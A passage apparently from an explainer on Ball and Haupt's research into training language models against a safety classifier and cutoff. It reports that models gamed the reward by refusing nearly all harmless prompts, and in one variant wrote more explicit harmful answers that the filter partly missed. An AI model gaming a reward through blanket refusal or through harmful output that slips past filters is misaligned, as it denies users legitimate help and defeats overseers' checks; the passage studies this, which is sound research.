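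Without the usefulness score, the smallest model stayed far from the cutoff by refusing nearly everything. Its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24 on a scale that starts at 1. Weak classifiers caused a similar problem in a larger model. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with Google's ShieldGemma 2B as its filter, also without a usefulness score, its average helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

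Ball and Haupt also tried labelling the request first. If a classifier called the request unsafe, the model got a higher reward for a clearly unsafe answer, which the filter should catch easily. Otherwise, it got a higher reward for a clearly safe answer. Harmfulness and helpfulness both got worse, with Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness rising from 0.19 to 0.29 and its helpfulness falling from 2.72 to 2.48. The models refused less and wrote more explicit harmful answers, and the filter missed some of them.

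The original reward has a milder version of the same weakness, because it gives a flagrantly harmful answer as large a bonus as a plainly harmless one. That is acceptable only while a reliable filter screens the model's answers, so the method is a poor fit for models with public weights. The method also depends on the classifier being right when it is confident. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that a classifier may be confidently wrong about some types of harm, and that the model might then produce more harmful answers of those types.

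Training also ties the model to a particular filter and cutoff. After training, at least 97% of the answers to jailbreak prompts scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, so moving the cutoff between those values would reclassify very few of them. Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when an operator replaces the filter.
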